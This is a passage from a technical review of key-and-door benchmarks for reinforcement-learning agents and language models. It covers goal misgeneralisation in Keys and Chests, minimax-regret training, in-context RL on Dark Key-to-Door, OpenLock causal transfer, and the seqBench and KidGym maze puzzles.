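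These agents would pass the moved-key test, because they found keys all over mazes they had never seen. But they had not learned when a key is useful. In terms of options, they had a good policy for fetching a key but the wrong condition for starting it. Measuring only how often they fetched keys would not have revealed the problem. Suau's agents made the opposite mistake by walking to the door without a key they needed. Both groups had learned behavior that worked throughout training, and they followed it regardless of whether the situation called for it.

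### A goal or an attraction to keys

A simpler explanation, which does not involve a goal, is that the network may have learned to move the agent toward anything that looks like a key, without representing keys as worth having. The inventory episodes favour this explanation, because an agent that wanted more keys would gain nothing by chasing the ones it already held. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so the colour apparently attracted it more than the shape.

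They also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares how probable a trajectory is under two families of policies: "agents", which tend to move toward some goal, and "devices", which follow fixed rules. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to trajectories that led to a goal's former position. The probability was 0.07 for trajectories that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

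However, a program had generated these trajectories, and the devices could react only to the square in front of them. No device could follow a rule like "move toward the nearest key on the screen", so the test would probably classify a system that followed such a rule as an agent. The test cannot determine whether the Keys and Chests agents had a goal.

A follow-up experiment in CoinRun suggests that it is better to test the agent in a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through this wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

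In Keys and Chests, an experimenter could put one key near the agent and a group of three further away, with too little time to collect them all. An agent that aims to collect as many keys as possible should go to the group, while one that just heads for the nearest key would go to the single one. The experimenter could also recolour the keys, or hide the inventory display to see whether the agent still collects keys it doesn't need.

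The network's predictions of future reward could provide further evidence. If the agent already holds enough keys for every remaining chest, and adding another key to the picture still raises the predicted reward, the network treats spare keys as valuable. But this would not show what drives the agent's movements. In CoinRun, for example, the predicted reward was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran on past it.

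### Choosing training levels by regret

One remedy is to include some levels with spare keys in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs, and whether a program can make better use of a few. They built a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare levels that reveal the problem have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of rare levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also did runs with none and with only rare levels. All the main test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

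In this version, the agent's input shows inventory keys on a separate layer from keys in the maze. The agents still collected too many keys when the rare levels made up too little of the training, so confusion about the inventory display cannot be the main cause. The agents may still have simply been attracted to the keys in the maze.

Ordinary RL training maximises the average return, so it only weakly corrects mistakes in rare levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels have spare keys. An agent that earns nothing in those levels and plays perfectly in the rest falls short of the best possible average by at most α. If α is 0.001 and training stops within 0.001 of the best average, the agent may still have learned the wrong behaviour.

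Minimax regret looks at the worst case instead. The aim is to find the policy whose highest regret in any level, measured as in the earlier work on generated mazes, is as low as possible:

min over policies π of max over levels θ of [ best return in θ − return of π in θ ]

If the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of levels, even if some of them were rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this aim avoids goal misgeneralisation to that degree. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level and that the program choosing the levels can find the worst ones.

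When the researchers selected levels by low return instead of high regret, the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. A level with no reachable chest gives every agent the lowest possible return, so this method favors it even though agents learn nothing from it. Its regret is zero because even the best policy earns nothing there.

The program keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Suppose one generated level in 1,000 has spare keys. After generating 409,600 levels, the program will have produced about 410 of these. If the agent does badly in them and the program keeps them all, they make up a tenth of the buffer, a hundred times their original share. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels in the buffer, for example by moving a wall or a key, so it can make more levels like a rare one after finding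 it once.

The results depended on how the program estimated the best possible return. One version computed it exactly by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The table shows how the agents did in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

| Choice of training levels | Estimate of the best return | Result |
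|---|---|---|
| Random | none | good only when about 10% of training levels had spare keys |
| ACCEL | exact | good at every share tested above zero |
| ACCEL | best return so far | worse than with random levels |

With exact estimates, ACCEL therefore worked even when only one generated level in 100,000 had spare keys. This is strong evidence that the agents could learn when to stop collecting keys and had previously lacked enough relevant experience. It does not show that they could work this out from levels where every key was useful.

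A plausible explanation for the failure with the other estimate is that the agent's own record is misleading when the agent never opens some of the chests. A needless trip for keys barely reduces the agent's return if it still opens every chest in time. Later rewards count for slightly less, but even a delay of the full 128 steps would reduce a chest's value by only about 12%. High regret must therefore come mainly from chests that the agent never opens.

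Suppose three chests are within reach in a level with spare keys, but the agent has always opened just one. Its true regret is about 2, but its best return so far equals its usual return, so its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary level, the agent might open two chests on average and have opened three once, which gives an estimate of 1. The program keeps the ordinary level and discards the one the agent needs. ACCEL makes this worse by filling the buffer with altered copies of the wrong levels, and it did worse here than a simpler method that only replays existing levels.

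Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did well in such levels but worse when keys were scarce, so agents need to train on both kinds of level.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations could not change the number of keys or chests, so it could not create the rare levels with spare keys if the generator never produced any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version that could switch a level between 3 keys with 10 chests and 10 keys with 3 chests. This version filled its buffer with such spare-key levels even when the generator produced none. But the researchers had to build in the switch, which required knowing in advance which change would expose the problem.

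## Dark Key-to-Door and agents that learn within their context

Dark Key-to-Door hides both the key and the door, so an agent cannot know where to go in a new task. It has to search, remember what it found and use that on its next attempt. Researchers use Dark Key-to-Door to test agents that improve over several episodes while their network weights stay fixed.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted Dark Key-to-Door from an earlier version of Key-to-Door. The agent is in an empty room of 9 by 9 squares and observes only its own coordinates. It earns 1 point the first time it steps on the key's square and 1 more if it then reaches the door, for a maximum of 2 per episode. After 50 steps, the agent starts again from a random square, but the key and door stay where they were.

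The key and the door can each be on any of the 81 squares, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. A 10×10 grid gives 10,000.

In its first episode, an agent can visit at most 51 of the 81 squares, so even a perfect search will often miss the key or the door. Once the agent knows where both are, it needs only about 12 moves on average to reach the key and then the door. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, note that the best possible agent should solve any of these tasks within four episodes.

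Because the starting position changes, an agent that repeats a previously successful list of moves will usually fail. To succeed, it has to head for a remembered square from wherever it is. The random start also makes agents less likely to treat their position as a sign that they hold the key, a habit that Suau studied.

### Algorithm distillation

An agent doing in-context reinforcement learning gets better at a new task by using its network's input, called the context, while the network's weights stay fixed. The context holds the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards, including those from earlier episodes. Laskin and colleagues trained a Transformer to do this with a method they call algorithm distillation.

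The researchers first trained ordinary RL agents, each on a single key–door pair. They recorded each agent's observations, actions and rewards from its first random moves to its final policy, collecting 2,000 of these learning histories.

They then trained the Transformer on stretches of the histories that covered several episodes. It learned to predict each action by minimising

−Σ log P(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t)

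Here a_t is the action the RL agent took at step t, o_t is what it observed, and h_(t−1) is everything earlier in the stretch. This is behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrator is still learning. The agent improves over a history, so the network predicts later actions better if it uses the earlier episodes to work out how the agent will improve next.

At test time, the context starts empty and the key and door are in new places. The Transformer chooses an action, and the program adds the result to the context. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

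On mostly unseen pairs, the Transformer's return rose close to the best possible, with much less experience than the RL agents it imitated had needed. Each of those agents had trained as 100 parallel copies, but the Transformer learned from the record of one copy at a time, in which the agent improves faster than that copy's experience alone would allow. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up with single agents by keeping only every tenth episode of each history.

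### What the histories must contain

When Laskin and colleagues trained the same network on recordings of expert agents alone, it improved only slightly from one episode to the next. The experts already knew where to go, so their recordings contained no searching to imitate. Laskin and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to episodes in which the agent started near the key by chance.

Improvement began when the context covered about one episode, but near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

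The number of training tasks mattered too. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 key–door pairs did not improve on the test pairs. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat but still did poorly, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

With few training pairs, a test pair will often have its key or door on a square where the network has never encountered one. If the training pairs are random, the share of new pairs in which both squares are familiar is about

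(1 − (80/81)^n)²

where n is the number of training pairs. This comes to 14% for 37 pairs, 72% for 151 and almost 100% for 1,212. Since the network trained on 151 pairs did poorly even though most test pairs combined familiar squares, unfamiliar squares can explain only part of its difficulty.

### Returns on unseen pairs

Tarasov and colleagues compared algorithm distillation (AD) with Transformers that learn to estimate each action's future reward. One of these used CQL, the method from the earlier Key-to-Door experiments. Each agent played 100 episodes on each of 100 unseen pairs. The table gives the total reward on the 9×9 grid as a share of an expert's, so a score of 1 corresponds to an average return of about 2.

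| Training pairs | Histories per pair | AD, training pairs | AD, unseen pairs | CQL, training pairs | CQL, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 training pairs and one history for each, AD earned about 1.5 points per episode on unseen pairs, and the CQL version earned about 1.8. Both did roughly as well on unseen pairs as on the training pairs.

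With 250 training pairs, both did clearly worse on unseen pairs, but the gap closed with more training pairs. By the formula above, about 91% of the unseen pairs combined a familiar key square with a familiar door square, so the gap was mostly due to a lack of systematicity.

Learning to estimate rewards helped most when the data was poor. Tarasov and colleagues also trained on only the first third of each history, when the RL agents were still playing badly. With 1,000 pairs and five histories for each, AD then scored 0.45 on unseen pairs, while a version based on DQN scored 0.85.

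The histories do not have to come from agents that are learning. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, generated artificial ones with a program that knew where the key and door were. The program started with only random actions and gradually took fewer of them. In one experiment, they kept enough randomness to limit the program's return to at most 1.0. A Transformer trained on these histories reached a return of 1.74 on unseen pairs.

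An agent cannot earn the door's point without the key's, so a return of 1.74 means that it reached the door with the key in 74% to 87% of episodes. The program it had imitated rarely did so. The agent may have done better because it learned to return to any square that had given a reward, so that practice at returning to keys also helped it return to doors.

### Retrieving earlier attempts

Long episodes are a problem for these methods because the context has to hold more than one of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) introduces RA-DT, which keeps past episodes in an external memory instead. RA-DT adds this memory to the Decision Transformer, which chooses actions to fit a desired reward.

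RA-DT turns the agent's latest moves into a list of numbers and looks for stored stretches of experience with similar lists. It ranks them by

similarity + α × return

where the return is that of the episode the stretch came from, and α sets how much it counts. The network then uses the best matches to choose its next action. RA-DT's own context held only 50 steps, while the methods it was compared with kept two whole episodes.

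Schmied and colleagues trained on 80 key–door pairs and tested on 20 others, with 40 episodes for each, on grids of 10×10, 20×20 and 40×20 squares. On the two smaller grids, RA-DT earned a higher average return on unseen pairs than AD and the ordinary Decision Transformer. They also tried a version of RA-DT that uses BERT, a language model trained only on text, to compare experiences. On the largest grid, this version did better than the one that compares them using a network trained on the task.

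The returns are on a different scale from those above because the agent earns a point for every step it stands on the door after taking the key. On the 10×10 grid, an episode lasts 100 steps and a direct trip takes about a dozen, so a perfect agent could earn almost 90 points. An agent that finds only the key earns 1. A high average return is good evidence that the agent reaches the door, but it also depends on how quickly the agent gets there.

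If the 80 training pairs were random, only about 31% of new pairs on the 10×10 grid would combine a key square and a door square already used in those roles in training, and fewer than 1% would on the 40×20 grid. Most of the test therefore involved new positions as well as new pairings. Eighty pairs is within the range where Laskin and colleagues found that AD did poorly, so RA-DT's lead might be smaller with more training pairs.

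### Q-targets and the limits of a blind search

In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) held out 1,312 of the 6,561 pairs of key and door positions on the 9×9 grid and trained on the other 5,249. Almost every square must have held the key in some training pairs and the door in others, so the held-out pairs are new combinations of familiar positions.

Their method, QTPT, trains a Transformer to estimate the value Q of each action from the context. The target for the action at step t is

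y_t = r_t + max_a′ Q(x_(t+1), a′)

Here r_t is the reward at that step, and x_(t+1) is the context and position that follow. The target adds the immediate reward to the highest value the network currently predicts for the next step. The network can therefore learn that an action is good even if the recorded agent seldom took it.

Lin and colleagues compared QTPT with a Transformer that learns to copy the recorded actions. They trained each model on random moves and, separately, on the moves of an expert that searches the room in a spiral. QTPT did better in most of their tests, but not on Dark Key-to-Door with expert data. They attribute this exception to rewards being too rare to learn from.

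There may be a simpler explanation. In their description, the agent always starts in a corner, and the positions of the key and door change between episodes. If so, nothing it finds in one episode helps in the next, and it has only 50 moves to search an unknown room. A search that never visits a square twice finds the key 63% of the time and reaches the door about 20% of the time, for an average return of about 0.8. No strategy can do better, because each move checks only one square. If the spiral is such a search, QTPT could at best match an agent that copies it.

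On this reading, a return of 0.8 would be excellent, but in Tarasov and colleagues' experiments it would be poor. The test would also measure how well an agent searches, not whether it can go back to a key it has found before.

QTPT depended heavily on its context in Dark Room, which has a single hidden goal. It averaged 14.46 points after training on random data and 18.29 after training on expert data, but only 0.38 and 0.34, respectively, without the context.

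### New pairs but no longer chains

New pairs of familiar squares test systematicity, and agents trained on 1,000 pairs can pass. But the test is easy because the room has no inner walls and the key's position doesn't affect how to reach the door. An agent that can walk to any remembered square can therefore visit two in a row.

The key always comes before the door. However, when both are invisible and earn one point each, "key" and "door" are only names for the first and second square. Swapping their positions gives another of the 6,561 pairs, so it does not test a new kind of order. Testing a new order would require some way for the agent to tell a key from a door.

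The point for taking the key also makes the task easier, because an agent can return to the squares that gave rewards, in the order it received them, without learning that the door depends on the key. This rule would not work in the Key-to-Door task of the earlier section, where taking the key earned nothing by itself.

Adding a third hidden square would test productivity. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained agents on Dark Key-to-Door and tested them on a longer chain. The closest test is Maze-Runner, in which Schmied and colleagues had agents visit one, two or three goals in a set order in a 15×15 maze. RA-DT earned about 0.65 points per episode in training mazes and about 0.4 in unseen ones, at one point per goal. It therefore reached the first goal in at most about 40% of episodes in unseen mazes, which is little evidence of whether it could follow the order.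 Schmied and colleagues do not describe a test with more goals than in training.

Tarasov and colleagues tested a different kind of recombination in a larger Dark Room with one goal. Some training histories came from a room where the actions worked normally, and others from a room where they had different effects, such as moving the agent in the opposite direction. In the test room, the normal effects applied in one half and the altered effects in the other. All the agents did worse there than in a room with a single set of effects. They had learned to handle either set but had trouble switching between them within an episode.

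Schmied and colleagues also question whether agents in these grid worlds learn from their context or merely copy successful behaviour from it. In their tests on robot tasks and on Procgen, the collection that includes Heist, no method improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks.

Moving the key partway through a run, once the agent reliably reaches it, could help distinguish the two. An agent that copies its past successes would keep going back to the old square, while one that has learned how to search should visit that square, get no reward and start looking elsewhere. But the key never moves in the training histories, so success on this test would be more informative than failure.

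## OpenLock and the order of levers

OpenLock is a simulated escape room in which an agent must push two levers in the right order before it can open a door. The first lever acts as the key, because the second won't move until the agent has pushed the first. Unlike a key, which looks the same in every maze, a lever gives no visible sign of its role, so the agent must experiment in each new room to learn what each lever does. *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task to compare people with deep RL agents, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

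### Two hidden structures

In OpenLock, seven levers surround a robot arm. Three or four are grey and belong to the lock, while the white ones never move. Nobody tells the agent what the colours mean. It gets three actions per attempt, enough to push two levers and then the door, before the room resets. Pushing a locked lever uses up an action but has no effect.

The levers follow one of two structures. The table shows how each works in a room with four grey levers, here called A, B, C and D.

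| Structure | How the levers work | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A releases B, C and D, and any of those unlocks the door | A, B, door; A, C, door; A, D, door |
| Common effect | B, C or D releases A, and A unlocks the door | B, A, door; C, A, door; D, A, door |

The agent has 30 attempts to find every solution. There are three, or two if the room has three grey levers. It has to find them all because a single solution fits either structure. If pushing the upper lever and then the left one opens the door, the upper lever could be the common cause, or the left one could be the common effect.

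There are 15 actions (pushing or pulling each lever, and pushing the door), which gives 15³ = 3,375 possible three-action attempts. An agent that has learned to push two different grey levers and then the door has 12 attempts left to consider in a four-lever room. If it tries these in random order without repeating any, it finds all three solutions in 9.75 attempts on average. An agent that also knows the structure, and watches what each action does, needs at most four attempts, one to identify lever A and three to carry out the solutions. Solving a room within 30 attempts is therefore little evidence that an agent knows the structure, and the number of attempts it takes is better evidence.

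### Keeping or switching the structure

In the transfer experiment, participants first solved six three-lever rooms with the same structure but different lever positions. They then attempted one four-lever room, which either kept the structure (congruent transfer) or switched to the other one (incongruent transfer). Two baseline groups worked only on four-lever rooms, five in a row.

A memorised sequence of actions stops working when the levers' positions change, as it does when the key in a maze is moved. The colours show which levers matter but not which comes first, so an agent can carry over only the pattern of the order, for example that one lever releases all the others.

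The best way to test for this is to compare the congruent and incongruent groups, which have had the same amount of practice and differ only in the structure they practised on. A comparison with untrained participants also reflects everything else people learn in the first few rooms, such as ignoring white levers and saving the last action for the door.

The fourth lever adds another solution, but every solution still requires using two levers and opening the door. OpenLock therefore tests whether agents can handle new arrangements and additional solutions, but it doesn't test productivity.

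### How people did

Edmonds and colleagues tested 240 students, 40 in each group. In both kinds of four-lever room, students who had trained on that room's structure needed significantly fewer attempts than those who had trained on the other structure. This is good evidence that people carried over something about the order of the levers.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these data, untrained people needed an average of 20.66 attempts, and 80 people with training, presumably the two congruent groups, needed 13.85. Some of this improvement was unrelated to the structure, because people also benefited from training when the structure then switched, according to the review *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020).

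In *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019) found that people learned quickly, with the clearest improvement after the first training room. They excluded 48 of 160 participants who missed a solution in at least one room, so this result describes the more successful learners.

### Deep RL and negative transfer

The 2018 study compared people with DDQN, a variant of DQN. The agent had 300 attempts per room and went through the training rooms 100 times, whereas people had 30 attempts and saw each room once. In common-cause test rooms, about 30% of the agent's attempts opened the door, whichever structure it had trained on. In common-effect rooms, 42% did after congruent training and 16% after incongruent training.

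Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the agent formed no useful abstraction. The gap between 42% and 16% suggests that its earlier training had some effect, but these percentages include repeats of the same solution, so they do not show how easily the agent found all three. The agent got worse during training in the baseline condition.

In *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019), Edmonds, Ma and colleagues tried more algorithms and allowed 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. The supplement to the published version (2020) gives the average number of attempts at the end of training. The table compares agents trained only on four-lever rooms with agents that had first trained on three-lever rooms with the same structure. TRPO is similar to PPO, and A2C is a form of actor-critic. A score of 700 means the agent never found all the solutions.

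| Algorithm | Common cause, no earlier training | Common cause, after three-lever rooms | Common effect, no earlier training | Common effect, after three-lever rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 6.59 | 644.59 | 36.15 | 483.27 |
| PPO | 8.75 | 85.17 | 121.14 | 700.00 |
| A2C | 27.23 | 24.68 | 30.05 | 616.62 |
| DQN | 696.47 | 699.87 | 697.64 | 693.39 |

DQN failed in every condition. For the other three algorithms, earlier training mostly made the agent much worse, an effect called negative transfer. The exception was A2C in common-cause rooms, where the average fell slightly.

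Memorisation would explain TRPO's 6.59 attempts, which look better than human performance. The agent saw the same five rooms 200 times, and the lever colours in its input probably let it tell them apart. Its input did not include which solutions it had already used. An agent that has memorised a room's three solutions and picks one at random each time needs 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 attempts on average to use them all. With two solutions, it needs 3, and TRPO averaged 3.79 in three-lever common-cause rooms. Such an agent has learned the answers for particular rooms, so it has little to carry over to a new one.

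Poor exploration may explain why earlier training did harm, whereas memorisation does not. An agent that strongly favours certain levers will seldom try others, and these agents earned a reward only the first time they found each solution. When the researchers added a small penalty for actions that changed nothing, the negative transfer almost disappeared in common-cause rooms, where PPO needed 7.09 attempts without earlier training and 7.32 with it. PPO still did badly in common-effect rooms with this penalty.

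The comparison with people is also uneven because people remember what they have tried. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the best strategy requires remembering earlier attempts, and suggested testing recurrent networks. Although the results are strong evidence against the agents tested, they are weak evidence about RL agents that have this kind of memory.

### A learner with two kinds of knowledge

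The 2019 study also introduced a learner that keeps its knowledge of individual levers separate from its knowledge of the order. It chooses actions by combining two estimates:

belief in a step ∝ P(something changes | colour, position, action) × P(step | structures that worked before, solutions found here)

The learner makes its first estimate from simple associations, by counting how often levers of each colour and in each position have moved. Over several rooms, grey levers move and white ones do not, while levers in every position sometimes move, so colour helps predict which levers will move but position does not. The learner keeps long-term counts across rooms and a second set that adapts faster within the current room.

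The second estimate comes from abstract causal schemas, which are patterns of cause and effect that don't specify particular levers. The learner starts with three: a single chain, a common cause and a common effect. After each room, it compares the solutions it found with each schema and gives more weight to the closest match. In a new room, it weights each possible structure by e^(−D), where D is the number of changes needed to turn that structure into the schema. A structure two changes away gets about 0.14 times the weight of an exact match. The learner then assigns the room's levers to the structure in every possible way and drops any assignment its experiments have ruled out.

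This learner had the same 30 attempts as people and saw each room once. In common-effect test rooms, it did significantly better after congruent training than after incongruent training. In common-cause rooms, the training structure made no significant difference to the learner, although it did to people.

Edmonds and colleagues also removed the learner's two halves, schemas and associations, one at a time. Without the schemas, it needed more attempts, and the structure it had trained on no longer mattered, so the schemas account for the transfer between structures. Without the associations, it had to try many assignments of levers to the right structure before one worked.

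The experiment shows that an agent can transfer an order of steps if it represents the order separately from the objects. But the designers supplied this separation through the schemas rather than leaving the learner to discover it. They also had the program list every possible structure in advance, which would quickly become impractical with more levers. Much of the ability to recombine steps was therefore built in, as it was with ZALT in the earlier maze experiments.

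### Language models in the same rooms

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on four-lever rooms. In the main version, the model received a written description of the levers, the result of each action, a full history of its attempts and the number of solutions left. For the transfer test, the prompt also listed all three solutions from another room with the same structure. In a common-cause room, for example, all three solutions begin with the same lever.

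The table gives success rates without the example solutions and the average number of attempts with and without them. For people, the last column refers to practice in three-lever rooms.

| | Success, common cause | Success, common effect | Attempts without help | Attempts after example or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 20.66 | 13.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.7% | 15.77 | 17.43 |
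| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 67.7% | 86.7% | 15.74 | 12.92 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 100% | 9.08 | 7.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 86.2% | 19.35 | 17.32 |

Without help, three of the models needed significantly fewer attempts than untrained people, and DeepSeek did about as well as they did. The example solutions helped the models less than practice had helped people. Only Gemini's overall improvement was statistically significant. Claude's was nearly as large in percentage terms but varied more between runs, so it could be chance. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with the example.

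Xiang and colleagues found that practice cut the number of attempts people needed for their first solution from 8.97 to 4.99, but no model reached its first solution significantly faster with the example. On the second solution, Gemini improved from 3.30 attempts to 1.13, and DeepSeek from 7.52 to 5.57.

Xiang and colleagues call this grounding before generalising. A model first has to connect the abstract structure to the levers in the new room by finding one solution. It can use the structure only after this step, which they call environmental grounding. They say people use the structure from the first attempt, and they consider this difference qualitative. They also concede that the delay may partly reflect how models generally learn from examples in a prompt.

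### Does the first solution test the structure?

The number of attempts before the first solution is a poor measure of structural knowledge. An agent that knows which four levers are active in a common-cause room can push them one at a time until one moves, then push another. This finds the first solution in 1.75 attempts on average. An agent that also knows the structure can do no better, because it still has to find out which lever is A.

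The structure helps much more with the second solution. An agent that knows the structure can find it in one attempt, while an agent that tries the remaining pairs of active levers in random order needs four on average. Gemini's 1.13 attempts are close to the minimum, so its delayed improvement is what we would expect from an agent that understood the structure all along.

People may have found their first solutions faster because of other things they learned in practice. An agent that tries pairs of levers in random order needs an average of 10.75 attempts to find its first solution if it chooses from all seven levers, but only 3.25 if it knows which four are active. Learning that the grey levers are the active ones could save more than the four attempts that people saved. The models had less chance to learn this because their example solutions identified levers by position, and the colours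 could differ between rooms.

The study also did not test the models in an incongruent condition. If Gemini had found its second solution just as quickly after seeing examples of the other structure, that would show that the examples had helped in some more general way. Without this comparison, the study cannot separate knowledge of the structure from familiarity with the task, for models or for people.

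Xiang and colleagues also report that every model did better on one structure than the other, while people did not. But the difference in Claude's number of attempts was not statistically significant, and the claim about people holds only for their performance without training. In the 2018 study, people needed significantly more attempts for common-effect rooms by the fifth baseline room, and again in the transfer rooms.

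### What people and models see

People saw a picture of the room and clicked on levers, while the models in the main comparison read text. When the models received only images, which is closer to what people saw, GPT-5.2's average rose from 15.77 to 27.55 attempts and Claude's from 15.74 to 21.37. Gemini still solved every room. The finding that models match or beat people at discovering solutions therefore depends partly on the input format, and so does any conclusion about how well they reason.

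The written history also meant that the models didn't have to remember what they had tried, whereas people did. Both could see how many solutions were left, which matters because an agent that knows some remain has a reason to keep looking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CausaLab*, another test of causal discovery, that stopping too early was a major weakness of language-model agents.

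A fairer comparison would let the models play the six training rooms themselves, with grey levers always active, and then give them a four-lever room with either the same structure or the other one. The researchers could record how many attempts each model needed for every solution after the first, because knowing the structure helps most with those. The four models tested date from late 2025, so newer ones might also do better.

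## Language models on key-and-door puzzles

An RL agent that fetches the key in DoorKey must have learned to do so by playing the game, but a language model may fetch it because many stories and game guides in its training data mention that keys open locked doors. The language model's success is therefore weaker evidence that it can learn a new step from experience and reuse it.

An experimenter can generate a maze that no model has seen, but the model's training data will still include text about keys and doors. To address this, the experimenter can state a rule that contradicts what the model has read, or disclose no rules and use objects that don't look like keys, much as OpenLock does with its levers. The simplest puzzles do neither, but experimenters can use them to measure precisely how success falls as the route gets longer.

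### Writing out the whole route

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) describes each maze to the model as a list of sentences. It might use one sentence for a locked door between rooms C3 and D3, another for the key that door requires (key 5), and a third for the key's location (room E4). The model has to get a character named Bob to another named Alice. It replies with the complete list of Bob's actions, so it gets no feedback after each move and cannot correct a mistake. The prompt includes three solved examples, the longest of which has three locked doors.

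The model can infer from prior knowledge that Bob will need keys, but not which ones, because the key numbers are arbitrary. It has to find the right key in the text, much as the Box-World agents with arbitrary codes had to learn which key fitted which lock.

seqBench varies three things separately. The first is path length, the number of actions in the shortest solution. The program does not set this directly, but it generates so many mazes that the researchers can pick out those with the length they want. The second is backtracking, which they measure by the number of locked doors on the route, from none to seven. The third is the noise ratio, the number of distracting sentences for each useful one, from 0 to 1. Only one route connects any two rooms, so the model has little searching to do.

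The program places the locks by working backwards from the goal. It picks a room for a key, locks a door between that room and the goal, then treats the key's room as the new goal and repeats. Bob starts in the last room it picks, which holds his first key. A maze with two locked doors therefore needs at most one detour.

### How success falls with length

In the main experiment, the mazes filled a 40×40 grid and had two keys and no distracting sentences. The researchers chose 40 problems of each length and gave every model five attempts at each. An answer counted only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. Success fell roughly along the curve

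P(L) = e^(−L/L₀)

where L is the number of actions and L₀ is the length at which success has dropped to about 37%. In the main comparison, L₀ ranged from 1.6 actions for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to 85.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini's curve gives 79% success at 20 actions, 56% at 50, 31% at 100 and 3% at 300.

This is the q^n baseline with actions in place of sub-goals, since e^(−L/L₀) equals q^L when q = e^(−1/L₀). It implies that Gemini gets each action right 98.8% of the time and Llama 53.5%. Ramezanali and colleagues found that models made their first mistake earlier as the solution got longer, and that an error at step 5 was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. The baseline alone doesn't explain this difference, because it makes an error at step 5 equally likely in both.

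The fit also seems to be approximate. In another experiment, Gemini solved over 70% of problems with 40 to 60 actions, two keys and no distracting sentences, whereas the fitted curve predicts about 56%. If accuracy per action declines as problems get longer, success should start above a simple exponential curve and then fall faster, which would be consistent with both findings.

Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the expected difficulty of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the start. This is plausible because the model can plan before it writes. If the plan is wrong, the first mistake may appear early in the list even though the model did not slip at that action. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, since 300 actions take only about 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and some models can take in a million.

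Even when the researchers kept the path length between 40 and 60 actions, every model did worse as the number of locked doors rose from zero to five, and some wrote longer answers. Fetching keys therefore adds difficulty beyond the extra walking. The experiment is close to a test of productivity, because five locks is more than any example in the prompt contained, but nobody knows how many locks the puzzles in the models' training data had.

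Adding distracting sentences also reduced Gemini's success, from over 70% at a noise ratio of 0 to about 20% at a ratio of 1. Shuffling the sentences made little difference. Some of the distractors describe connections or keys that do not exist in the maze. If the text doesn't mark these sentences as false, a model that relies on them has reasoned correctly from bad information, so the drop does not only reflect a failure to ignore irrelevant facts.

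### Skipped steps

Models in seqBench typically failed by leaving out necessary actions. As routes got longer, most of Llama-4 Maverick's actions still belonged to the solution (high precision), but it left out more of the required ones (falling recall). Ramezanali and colleagues also report that Gemini sometimes skipped the detour to a required key, which made the rest of its route impossible.

An agent can therefore fail to fetch a key even if it has learned what keys are for. But the recall figures do not show how often this happened, because a model also leaves out actions when it jumps between two unconnected rooms. Both of the failed routes illustrated in the paper contain such a jump. Counting missing key pickups separately from missing moves would show whether the models' errors involved sub-goals or the map.

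GPT-5 and OpenAI's open models showed the same decline with length. They were the newest models in the study and are now more than a year old, so the L₀ values are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A yellow key for a red door

Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) introduced KidGym, a set of 12 tasks for models that accept images, in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* In KidGym's Maze task, the model sees a small grid with a diamond behind one, two or three locked doors, and each key opens the door of its own colour. Decode Maze tests whether the model can follow a stated rule that conflicts with its prior knowledge. A panel beside the grid shows which key opens which door, and the colours no longer match. For example, a yellow key may open a red door.

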